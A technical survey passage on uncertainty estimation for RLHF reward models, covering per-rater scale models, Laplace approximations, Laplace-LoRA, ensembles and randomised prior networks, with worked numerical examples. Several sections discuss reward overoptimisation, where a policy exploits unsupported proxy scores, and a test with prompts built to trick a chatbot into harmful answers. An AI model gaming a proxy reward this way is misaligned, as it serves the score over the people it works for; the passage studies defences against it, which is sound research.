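The scale c(x) depends on rater characteristics such as age and education. A rater with a large c(x) nearly always picks the response with the higher reward, while one with c(x) = 0 picks at random. The reward is a linear head on frozen features. The loss is convex in the reward weights and in the scale weights separately, but not jointly, so the algorithm updates them in turn.

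Liu and colleagues prove that the estimates become normally distributed around the true values as the data grow, and they derive confidence intervals from this. These intervals are not Bayesian, but with enough data a posterior under the same model would have nearly the same width. The information about the reward weights is

I_rr − I_rc · I_cc⁻¹ · I_cr,

where I_rr is the information that the labels would carry if every rater's scale were known. The subtracted term is the cost of having to estimate the scales, and it widens the intervals. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons and three reward weights, the 95% intervals for rewards contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time. Those data came from the model itself, so the simulations check the mathematics but not whether people behave this way.

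The team then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons derived from scores given by 1,500 people in the PRISM dataset. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so either could have the higher reward. For two answers to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, with estimated rewards of 1.445 and −0.101, the interval was entirely above zero, from 0.38 to 2.71. In best-of-n sampling, choosing the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate raised gold reward model scores by 0.7% to 2.2%.

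The intervals for differences are probably too wide. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two rewards because they treat answers from different language models as independent. But both rewards depend on the same estimated weights, so the formula leaves out their covariance. The two intervals above have almost the same width, 2.321 and 2.324, although their prompts are unrelated. Such similar widths would make sense if most of each variance came from a component that all responses share, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

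A more basic problem is that the model treats disagreement as unreliability. It can fit the divided population exactly, with a gap of 2.2, a scale of 1 for the majority and a scale of −1 for the minority. Liu and colleagues interpret a scale of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour, but the minority may have different preferences. Reversing the signs of the gap and both scales would fit equally well, and only a fixed baseline term in the scale determines which group counts as reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, adds that one scale per rater is restrictive, since the same person may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly.

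### Which uncertainty to use

The pair that A has won three times out of three and the pair that divides the population differ in both kinds of uncertainty.

| | Three wins out of three | Divided population, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that A wins | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Variance of the next label | 0.1473 | 0.2436 |
| Epistemic part | 0.0199 | 0.0002 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.1274 | 0.2434 |
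| Entropy of the next label (nats) | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

A penalty meant to prevent overoptimisation should depend on epistemic uncertainty, because a policy gains by finding responses whose scores the data do not support. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives a penalty proportional to the variance of the reward and notes that it is useful only if that variance tracks epistemic uncertainty. Such a penalty would be very small for the divided pair, even though 40% of raters strongly prefer B.

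Penalising the variance across raters protects against that outcome, and the penalty does not shrink as data accumulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. When they scored answers by mean reward, one version of their model ranked the harmful answer above a safe one in 32% of cases. Using the 1st percentile of the reward distribution instead reduced this to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. However, the same rule also lowers the score of any response on which people reasonably differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures ensemble disagreement and variability between annotators separately, then combines them into a weight on the reward during policy training.

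Mutual information is the relevant quantity for choosing questions, and *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses it to select comparisons. Choosing by total entropy would keep sending raters back to the divided pair, even though another label on the other pair provides about a hundred times as much mutual information.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out that the source of the uncertainty may not matter when a system has to choose at once. It does matter when the system can defer to a person, because the source determines whom to ask. Any rater's answer helps with the first pair. With the divided pair, a randomly chosen rater agrees with a given user only 51% of the time, so following that rater is worse than choosing A, which suits the user 58% of the time. The user would give the same answer 82% of the time if asked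 twice.

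## The cost of exact inference and the Laplace approximation

When a reward gap could take only three values, Bayes' rule needed a few multiplications and one sum. A reward model has billions of weights, each of which can take any value, so the sum becomes an integral over all of them at once. Let U(θ) be the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/λ on each weight, and leaving out a constant,

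U(θ) = −Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

This is the ordinary training loss, summed instead of averaged, plus weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The posterior is

p(θ | D) = exp(−U(θ)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−U(θ)) dθ.

Computing U for one setting of the weights takes one pass through the comparisons. Computing Z exactly would require U for every possible setting.

### Why exact inference fails at scale

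The integral has no closed form. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) attributes this to the network's output being a non-linear function of its weights. Even with a linear head, the integral has no exact formula, because multiplying a Gaussian prior by sigmoids does not give another Gaussian. Evaluating it on a grid is also impractical, since with ten values per weight, a model with only ten weights already needs 10 billion evaluations.

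MCMC avoids computing Z, but it needs many passes through the data. Bayesian REX was fast because it varied only the weights of a small head. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) sampled every weight of a 20-layer image classifier using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the gradient of the log posterior to make long moves. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass over all 40,960 training images. Three chains of 290 samples each therefore needed about 61 million passes, spread over 512 of Google's TPU processors. If one pass over a set of human comparisons took an hour, 61 million passes would take about 7,000 years.

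Even this run did not cover the whole posterior, which has many peaks, or modes. Some modes are equivalent, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Others correspond to networks that behave differently. By a standard convergence test, the three chains agreed on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for test images. But *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) tested the same samples on corrupted images and found that the chains' accuracy differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corruption, far more than it varied within a chain.

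A better approximation to the posterior does not guarantee better predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues' posterior samples were more accurate than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks on ordinary test images, but less accurate on corrupted ones. Under heavy corruption, they were worse than a single conventionally trained network.

Predicting rewards with the posterior must also take little compute. PPO requires a reward for every response the policy generates, and best-of-n requires n rewards for every prompt. Averaging over ten sampled networks would take ten forward passes per response.

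### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that matches its peak and the curvature there. The method dates from the 18th century. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Laplace Redux* that it adds uncertainty estimates to a trained network with little computation.

The derivation starts with ordinary training, which looks for the weights θ* that minimise U. These are the most probable weights. Near them, a second-order expansion gives

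U(θ) ≈ U(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of U at θ*. There is no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian density, so

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ*, H⁻¹).

If U rises steeply in some direction, the comparisons determine that combination of weights well and its variance is small, whereas the variance is large in directions where U is nearly flat.

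To turn uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about rewards, the method treats the reward as linear near θ*:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ*(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ*),

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights. A linear function of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so the reward has mean r_θ*(x, y) and variance gᵀH⁻¹g. The mean is the score that the ordinary reward model already gives, and the approximation adds an error bar to it. For the gap between two responses, g_A − g_B takes the place of g, which accounts for the covariance between their rewards.

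If the gap has mean m and variance v, the posterior predictive probability is approximately σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)). Suppose again that A has beaten B three times out of three, and give the gap a Gaussian prior with variance 8/3, the same as the three-value prior's. The minimum of U is then at a gap of 1.48, where A has a 0.81 chance of winning. Each comparison adds 0.81 × 0.19, or 0.15, to the curvature, and the prior adds 0.375. The total is 0.83, so the variance is 1.21 and the predictive probability is 0.77. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives a mean of 1.66, a variance of 1.31 and a predictive probability of 0.79. The results differ because the Gaussian is symmetric and so misses the exact posterior's skew towards large gaps.

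The expansion also gives an estimate of how probable the observed comparisons are under a given λ, so researchers can choose the width of the prior without a validation set.

In practice, training often stops before it reaches a minimum. The slope is then not zero, and U may curve downwards in some directions, which would imply negative variances. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. For comparisons, this is

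G = Σ p(1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻)(g⁺ − g⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice and I is the identity matrix. G leaves out the second derivatives of the network itself, so it never implies a negative variance. In effect, it treats the network as a linear model whose features are the gradients. Daxberger and colleagues note that the linearised reward is also the better match for this matrix: drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the full network on them can give poor predictions.

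The main obstacle is the size of the matrix, which grows with the square of the number of weights.

| Weights treated as uncertain | Number of weights | Entries in the Hessian | Storage at 4 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 8 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 256 exabytes |
| LoRA weights | 10 million | 10¹⁴ | 400 terabytes |
| Linear head | 4,096 | 17 million | 67 megabytes |

The number of multiplications needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights. Inversion takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications for the head, 10²¹ for the LoRA weights and 5 × 10²⁹ for the whole network, so the calculation as derived is feasible only for the head.

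### Uncertainty in the head only

With a fixed backbone, the reward is wᵀz, where z is the response's feature vector, and its gradient with respect to w is z itself. The Hessian becomes a weighted sum over feature differences,

H = Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

and the variance of a reward is zᵀH⁻¹z. In this case the reward really is linear in the weights, and the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Hessian. The loss is also convex, so there is only one peak. The remaining approximation is the Gaussian shape.

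Suppose responses have two features, correctness and humour. Raters judge 1,000 pairs of responses that differ by one unit in correctness but not in humour. If p(1 − p) averages 0.2 and λ is 1, the diagonal entries of H are 201 for correctness and 1 for humour. The reward gap between two new responses then has a standard deviation of 0.07 if they differ by one unit in correctness alone, and 1, the same as under the prior, if they differ by one unit in humour alone.

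*RewardUQ* gives each response's score an error bar of √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Like any error bar on a raw score, it includes uncertainty that is shared between responses and cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

The error bar adds very little computation. According to Hahami and colleagues, each query requires one forward pass plus one matrix-vector product. For 4,096 features, that product takes 17 million multiplications. A forward pass through 8 billion weights takes roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word), so computing the error bar for a whole response takes about 0.2% as much computation as processing one token.

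*RewardUQ* simplifies the Hessian further by dropping the factors p(1 − p). These change whenever the head's weights change, so keeping them would mean recomputing the whole sum after each round of new labels. Without them, each new comparison adds one term. But this gives every comparison too much weight. Since p(1 − p) is never above 0.25, replacing it with 1 overstates the information in a near-tie by a factor of 4, and in a comparison with a three-point gap by a factor of 22. *RewardUQ* multiplies its error bars by an adjustable constant, which could correct a uniform error but not one that varies between comparisons. Features that appear mainly in easy comparisons will seem better determined than they are.

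Software usually averages the loss over the N comparisons instead of summing it, so a weight decay of λ in training corresponds to Nλ in the Hessian of the summed loss. The printed formulas in *RewardUQ* use λ in both places, which makes the prior in the Hessian N times weaker than the one used in training.

Computing H requires the original comparisons, which developers often lack when they use someone else's reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this requirement by calculating how far the reward model's weights would have to move for each response to switch from above to below its group's average reward, or the reverse. Doing this for all the weights takes a separate gradient for every response, and memory ran out even with relatively small reward models, so they vary only the head's weights.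 The required movement is then the difference between the response's reward and the average, divided by the distance between its features and the average features.

The measure used by Ono and colleagues treats every direction as equally uncertain, so correctness and humour in the example above would count the same. Dividing by the Laplace standard deviation of the same difference would also account for which features the raters had compared.

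When the features are fixed, as in Bayesian REX, the backbone limits how informative the error bars can be. *RewardUQ* found that a linear head did much better on a backbone already trained as a reward model than on a general-purpose one.

### Uncertainty in the LoRA weights

LoRA weights are spread through the network, so treating them as uncertain also makes the features uncertain. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to these weights. The paper's version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had about 6 million LoRA weights, whose Hessian would have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries.

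Yang and colleagues reduced the size of the Hessian with Kronecker factors. This approximation ignores correlations between weights in different matrices. It builds each weight matrix's block of the Hessian from two smaller matrices, one that averages products of the inputs and one that averages products of the gradients at the outputs. For an 8 by 4,096 LoRA matrix, which has 32,768 weights, the full block has about 1.1 billion entries, while the two factors have 64 and 16.8 million. The larger factor is still as big as the 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix that LoRA avoids training, so they stored only a low-rank version of it.

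This structure assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. It also treats errors in the two LoRA matrices, A and B, as independent, although only their product affects the reward. Doubling A and halving B leaves the reward unchanged, so the data cannot determine their separate sizes. A cruder option keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian and ignores all correlations between weights. Yang and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve calibration.

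Laplace-LoRA was tested on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions using the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On a small set of common-sense questions called Winogrande, a model with ordinary fine-tuning was 67% accurate and had a calibration error of 31.2 percentage points. Laplace-LoRA reduced the error to 2.1 points when applied to all the LoRA weights, and to 22.8 points when applied only to those in the output layer.

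That comparison exaggerates the advantage of covering every layer. On a larger Winogrande set, when the team chose λ from the training data, the output-layer version had an error of 22.6 points, barely below the 23.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. When they used validation data to choose both λ and the stopping point, the output-layer version's error was 3.8 points, slightly better than the 4.8 for all layers. Its weaker result therefore seems to come partly from a badly chosen prior.

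Calibration also remained poor on unfamiliar subjects. After fine-tuning on elementary science questions, the model's calibration error on law questions was 35.2 points, and Laplace-LoRA lowered it only to 24.7.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, was often nearly as good. It divides all of a model's outputs by one constant chosen on validation data. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) also found it competitive on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. However, temperature scaling cannot help with overoptimisation of a reward model, because dividing every reward by the same constant leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, and best-of-n would return the same response. A Laplace variance differs between responses, so it can change which one is chosen.

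Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA's results were inconsistent across datasets and that its memory use grew steeply with model size. It also did worse than the other Bayesian methods in a test where models chose their own training examples ten at a time. The team suspects that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the Hessian. Yang and colleagues had reported only 1% to 5% more memory use, but they measured it during fine-tuning and the collection of the Kronecker factors. Samplawski and colleagues measured it during prediction, when the linearised formula needs gradients for every input. Memory use during prediction matters most for a reward model, because it has to score a very large number of responses.

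### What a single peak leaves out

All these versions place one Gaussian around one trained network. Suppose the longer answer in every training comparison is also the more accurate one. One network might learn to reward length and another accuracy, and both would fit the data. A Gaussian around the length-based network covers only small changes to that network. If the network's features barely encode accuracy, none of those changes will make it reward accuracy instead, and the error bar on a long, wrong answer may be small.

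Fixing the backbone makes the loss convex and removes the other peaks, but it does not solve this problem because it excludes networks that would have learned different features. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining disagreed, which suggests that such differences matter.

Izmailov and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional slice of the posterior through three samples from the same chain, and the samples appeared to lie on three separate peaks. They therefore expect Gaussian approximations to miss many good solutions. Their chain could still move between such regions, so the peaks probably connect through dimensions outside the slice, but a single Gaussian would not fit that shape either.

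### A test against overoptimisation

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models in an experiment that used the gold-model design. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and human preferences. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on 10,000 example responses. It generated two responses to each training prompt, and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers used LoRA to train a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on those choices, then applied the Laplace approximation to its LoRA weights.

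For the test, the policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the team reused these responses for every value of n. When the responses to a prompt are ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, the i-th response is the best of n random draws with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(12,500, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score for any n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats.

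The team compared two ways of lowering a response's reward according to its variance Λ:

r − k√Λ and r − kΛ.

Suppose one response has a reward of 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and another has a reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Best-of-n without a penalty picks the first. With k = 1, the standard-deviation penalty gives penalized rewards of 2.5 and 2.8, and the variance penalty gives 1.75 and 2.96, so both pick the second.

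Without a penalty, the gold score rose and then began to fall at large n. Both penalties gave considerably better gold scores. The penalties also grew with n, as expected if selection is reaching responses that the proxy's training data do not support. In the main tests, which used k from 1 to 10, the two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at low divergence. With k as high as 30, the standard-deviation penalty's performance deteriorated more, possibly because the variance penalty is smaller when the standard deviation is below 1.

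Both penalties use the variance of the raw score. Suppose all responses to a prompt share part of that variance, and the shared part is independent of the rest. Under the variance penalty, the shared part lowers every response's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which response is chosen. Under the standard-deviation penalty, it makes the scores less sensitive to differences in the remaining variance. For example, two responses with variances of 0.04 and 1 have standard deviations that differ by 0.8. Adding a shared variance of 1 to both reduces the difference to about 0.4.

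The team also trained several proxies from different random seeds and averaged their rewards. This ensemble clearly beat the single model without a penalty, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved it further. For the combined variance, they assumed that the members' errors were independent:

Λ_ens = (1/M²) Σ Λ_i,

where M is the number of members. The formula ignores disagreement between the members' scores. Suppose five members each have a Laplace variance of 1 and their scores have a variance of 2. The formula gives 0.2. If each member is instead one possible explanation of the data, the total variance is 1 + 2 = 3. Training on the same comparisons also makes independent errors unlikely. The experiment therefore shows that averaging and Laplace penalties can work together, but it does not test an estimate that includes both kinds of uncertainty.

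This was an early, small-scale result. The proxy was about a hundredth the size of many current reward models, no people judged the final responses, and the paper plots the gains without summarizing them numerically. Its conclusion mentions a similar benefit in reinforcement learning, but the reported experiments cover only best-of-n. Better gold scores also do not show that the variances were correct, because a penalty can help just by tending to be larger for bad responses.

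### Choosing comparisons with a small head

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used the Laplace approximation to choose which responses to compare. Their training set keeps growing, so they would have to recompute the Hessian repeatedly. They therefore computed it exactly for a head of about 512 weights, where it has only 262,144 entries.

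At each step, the method draws a reward for every candidate response from the posterior and selects the candidate with the highest draw. It then selects a second candidate using a mixture of two rules. One favours candidates with a high predicted chance of winning, and the other favours the candidate whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain. A parameter α sets the mixture, from uncertainty alone at α = 0 to predicted chance of winning alone at α = 1.

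The language-model test used Pythia-70M for both the policy and the reward model, and a separate preference model, PairRM, in place of human raters. After 1,400 comparisons, the standard method with randomly chosen pairs reached 56.1% accuracy on held-out comparisons, averaged over three runs. The Bayesian versions reached 57.7% to 59.7%, depending on α. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, the standard method reached 54.9% and the Bayesian versions reached 58.7% to 63.5%.

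The differences are modest, and the reward models are weak. The standard method's accuracy varied by 2.2 points between runs in the first test, and it did worse in the second test despite having more data. The best result in the second test came from α = 1, which ignores the variance when choosing the rival, and the smallest gain came from α = 0. The advantage may therefore come more from comparing strong candidates than from finding uncertain ones. Training updated about 6 million weights in the last two layers, and the posterior covered less than 0.01% of them.

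The approach had a clearer advantage over Gaussian processes, whose computational demands grow as new comparisons bring in new items. Cercola and colleagues compared the two on a standard optimisation problem, the Rosenbrock function, using preferences between points instead of function values. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the neural network with a Laplace head completed all 4,000.

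## Ensembles, dropout and randomised priors

A Laplace approximation describes the uncertainty around one trained network, whereas an ensemble consists of several reward models that differ in their seeds, data samples or heads. The models should give similar scores where the human comparisons provide enough information to determine the reward. Elsewhere, their scores depend on arbitrary details of training and are likely to differ. The spread of the scores serves as the uncertainty estimate. According to *RewardUQ*, ensembles are the most common way to estimate uncertainty in reward models.

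### Measuring the spread

If K members give a response the rewards r₁ to r_K, with average r̄, the usual estimate is their standard deviation,

u(x, y) = √(Σ (r_k(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1)).

A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of this. For normally distributed rewards, its relative error is about 52% with three members, 36% with five and 7% with 100.

The formula means little until the members' rewards share a zero point. Suppose three members give response A rewards of 5, 1 and −3, and response B rewards of 3, −1 and −5. The rewards for each response have a standard deviation of 4, yet all three members rate A two points higher than B. The apparent disagreement comes from the arbitrary constant that each member adds to its rewards for all responses to the prompt.

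*RewardUQ* trains its ensemble members with the offset penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use. In the example, the penalty would pull every member towards rewards of 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and says practitioners often overlook it.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues shifted and rescaled each ensemble member's rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before averaging them. They trained a separate reward model for each game or simulated robot, so one constant per member was enough, but a language model's reward model may need a different constant for every prompt. Ensemble members that are different AI judges can also score on different scales. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) fits the conversion to a common scale on data held out from both training and the final evaluation.

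Measuring the spread of a quantity in which the constants cancel avoids the problem. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, use the variance of the members' preference probabilities. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) counts votes instead, and measures disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of members that favour one option. Vote counts do not reflect how strongly the members favour an option. Two members with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 have the maximum vote variance of 0.25, but the variance of their probabilities is only 0.0001.

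### What the members share

Ensembles need fewer computing resources when their members share more of the network, but sharing also limits how much the members can disagree. The table gives approximate figures for a five-member ensemble based on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Kind of ensemble | What differs between members | Weights trained | Backbone passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately pretrained | Everything, including the features learned in pretraining | 35 billion, in both pretraining and fine-tuning | 5 |
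| Separately fine-tuned | Starting weights of the head, order or sample of the comparisons | 35 billion | 5 |
| LoRA | The added matrices and the head | 90 million | 5 |
| Several linear heads | The head | 20,000 | 1 |
| Dropout | Which features are switched off | 7 billion, as for a single model | 1 if only the last features are masked |

The LoRA figure follows *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trained 1.25% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B. LoRA saves memory, but each member still computes its own features, so scoring a response takes one pass per member. *RewardUQ* tested heads on backbones of up to 32 billion parameters but stopped at 4 billion for LoRA and dropout because those methods needed more computation.

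Putting several heads on one backbone adds almost no computation to scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained policies against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three linear heads and graded them with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Under standard PPO, the gold score rose and then fell, and the three-headed model reduced this decline. However, the heads share any error in the backbone's features, a limitation that also applies to a Laplace approximation for the head. In *RewardUQ*, heads on a general-purpose backbone did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, both of which adapt the features to the comparisons.

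Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's features at each training step, which discourages reliance on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network several times with different random masks and treating the results as approximate posterior samples. *RewardUQ* applies dropout to the features just before the output layer of a policy trained by direct preference optimisation. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response.

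A linear head shows what dropout measures. If each feature is switched off with probability q, and the remaining ones are scaled up to compensate, the variance of the reward gap between two responses is

q/(1 − q) · Σ wᵢ²(z_A,ᵢ − z_B,ᵢ)²,

provided that both responses get the same mask. Take the earlier example in which raters compared 1,000 pairs that differed in correctness but never in humour. The trained weight would be about 1 for correctness and, with weight decay, 0 for humour. With q = 0.1, a one-unit difference in correctness has a dropout standard deviation of 0.33, and a one-unit difference in humour has a standard deviation of 0. The Laplace approximation gave 0.07 and 1. Dropout therefore reports the most uncertainty about the feature that the raters judged 1,000 times and none about the feature they never judged. Further comparisons would not reduce the 0.33, because it depends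 on the weight and the dropout rate. Masks in deeper layers have less predictable effects, but they too have a spread that somebody sets through the dropout rate.

### Does an ensemble approximate the posterior?

The Bayesian case for ensembles starts from the posterior predictive. Random draws from the posterior can approximate it, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. This result is standard, but researchers dispute whether separately trained networks can replace these draws.

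One premise of ensembling is that the posterior has many peaks, and that differences between peaks matter more than variation within each. If so, five networks from five peaks would reveal more than a Gaussian around one peak. Reward models with different pretraining disagree, which supports the premise, but the premise does not hold for linear heads on a frozen backbone, where the posterior has a single peak.

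The argument also requires training to reach each peak roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, which is not guaranteed. A peak's probability depends on its height and volume, while the chance that training ends there also depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the stopping time. The ensemble's average gives every member equal weight, so it does not correct for any mismatch.

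Finally, each network represents a whole peak of the posterior, but training finds the best-fitting weights instead of sampling from the plausible ones. In the earlier example, A beat B three times out of three, and the reward gap had a Gaussian prior with variance 8/3. Every member trained to completion on these data reaches the same gap, 1.48, so the ensemble's variance is 0, while the exact posterior variance is 1.31.

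Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a random resample of the comparisons, is a partial remedy. Gleave and Irving gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, separately for each member. In the example, a member would then train on the equivalent of zero, two, four or six wins and reach a gap of 0, 1.22, 1.68 or 1.97. The variance across members rises to 0.32, which is still a quarter of the exact value. No member scores B higher, because resampling cannot produce a loss that the raters never recorded.

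Critics also object that an ensemble has no explicit prior. Its starting weights partly serve as one, although developers usually choose them to make training stable. Suppose that a linear head trains without weight decay on comparisons between responses that never differ in humour. Each training step moves the weights only along feature differences that occur in the data, so the humour weight stays where it started. The members' humour weights therefore keep the standard deviation of the starting weights, whether that is 0.01 or 1. Weight decay removes even this spread by pulling every member's humour weight to zero, so the members agree exactly about humour even though the data contain no evidence about it.

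An ensemble can still be useful without matching the posterior, as Izmailov and colleagues found with corrupted images.

### Randomised prior functions

Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer proposed a way to give each member an explicit prior in 2018. Each member's reward is the sum of two networks,

r_k(x, y) = p_k(x, y) + d_k(x, y).

The prior network p_k has fixed random weights. Training adjusts only d_k, so that the sum p_k + d_k fits the comparisons. This trains d_k to correct p_k where there are comparisons, but nothing trains it to cancel p_k elsewhere, so the ensemble members keep their random differences there. Researchers can set the spread in those regions by choosing the scale of the prior networks.

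In linear regression with Gaussian noise, this method gives exact posterior samples if each member also trains on labels with fresh random noise added. Reward models learn from choices instead of labels with Gaussian noise, so their samples are only approximate. For the pair with three wins, each member draws a random gap from the prior and learns a correction to it, with a penalty on large corrections that matches the prior's width. With many members, the variances are as follows.

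| How the members differ | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0 |
| Resampled comparisons | 0.32 |
| Random priors | 0.65 |
| Random priors and resampled comparisons | 1.26 |
| Exact posterior | 1.31 |

The near match between the last two rows is partly luck, since this ensemble's average gap is 1.41 and the posterior mean is 1.66. The table still shows that random priors and resampling contribute different kinds of uncertainty. Random priors represent what was plausible before the data arrived, and resampling represents the randomness in the raters' answers.

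*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) obtained a similar effect with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero. For a linear head, this is equivalent to adding a fixed random function and penalising the learned correction to it. *RewardUQ* uses the same kind of penalty for its ensembles of small networks.

Dwaracherla and colleagues describe their model as an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input z, the epistemic index, along with the prompt and response. Each value of z selects one reward function, and drawing z at random samples a reward function from the approximate posterior.

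Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a larger version on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The backbone turns a prompt and response into features, which then go to three kinds of small network, each with two hidden layers:

- a main head, with 1,024 units per hidden layer, which provides the ordinary reward estimate
- 100 prior networks, with 256 units per hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed
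- 100 trained networks, with 1,024 units per hidden layer

The model returns the main head's reward when z = 0, and the sum of prior network z and trained network z when z is from 1 to 100. For each batch of 64 comparisons, the program first updates the backbone and the main head, then freezes the backbone and updates each of the 100 trained networks on the same batch.

Asghari and colleagues put the added parameters at well under 5% of the total, but the widths they give suggest a slightly higher figure. If the feature vector has 3,584 numbers, as in Gemma 2 9B, the trained networks have about 470 million weights and the prior networks about 100 million, together about 6% of the total. Either way, the overhead is small. One pass through the backbone serves all 100 reward functions, and evaluating them takes about 6% as much computation as processing a single token.

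Even before training, the random networks gave sensible uncertainty estimates. Asghari and colleagues sampled 16 answers to a question about whether a sentence expressed positive or negative sentiment, then computed the variance of the preference probability for each pair of answers. The variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral." Since the networks were untrained, the pattern must come from the backbone, which gives similar features to answers with similar meanings.

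The design has three limits. All 100 trained networks learn from the same comparisons without resampling. In the three-win example, this would give about half the exact variance. The prior networks' weights are fixed, but their inputs change as the backbone trains, so the priors drift. The design models uncertainty only in the heads, and Asghari and colleagues list modelling it deeper in the network as future work.

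### What the experiments found

Christiano and colleagues used ensembles in the work that made learning from comparisons practical for deep reinforcement learning. Raters compared clips of one or two seconds from Atari games and simulated robots. The team trained three reward models, each on its own resample of the comparisons. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed raters the pairs on which the three models disagreed most.

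Christiano and colleagues tested this rule against random choice, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. By Gleave and Irving's count, the rule helped in about three quarters of the tasks. It made performance worse in some others, and Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation. The ensemble members also started from random weights, so they shared no pretraining.

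Gleave and Irving tried the same idea on language models. They took a small pretrained model from the Gopher family, gave each ensemble member a new random head and fine-tuned the whole network on resampled comparisons of summaries. The program chose 4,096 comparisons to label, each from 16 random candidates. They tested three selection rules: greatest variance between members, predictions closest to 50%, and the highest reward according to a randomly chosen member. Over five runs, none of the rules significantly beat random choice.

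To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels sampled from a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the correct probability for each comparison, so they could check whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data made no significant difference. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so good calibration did not mean that the disagreement was informative.

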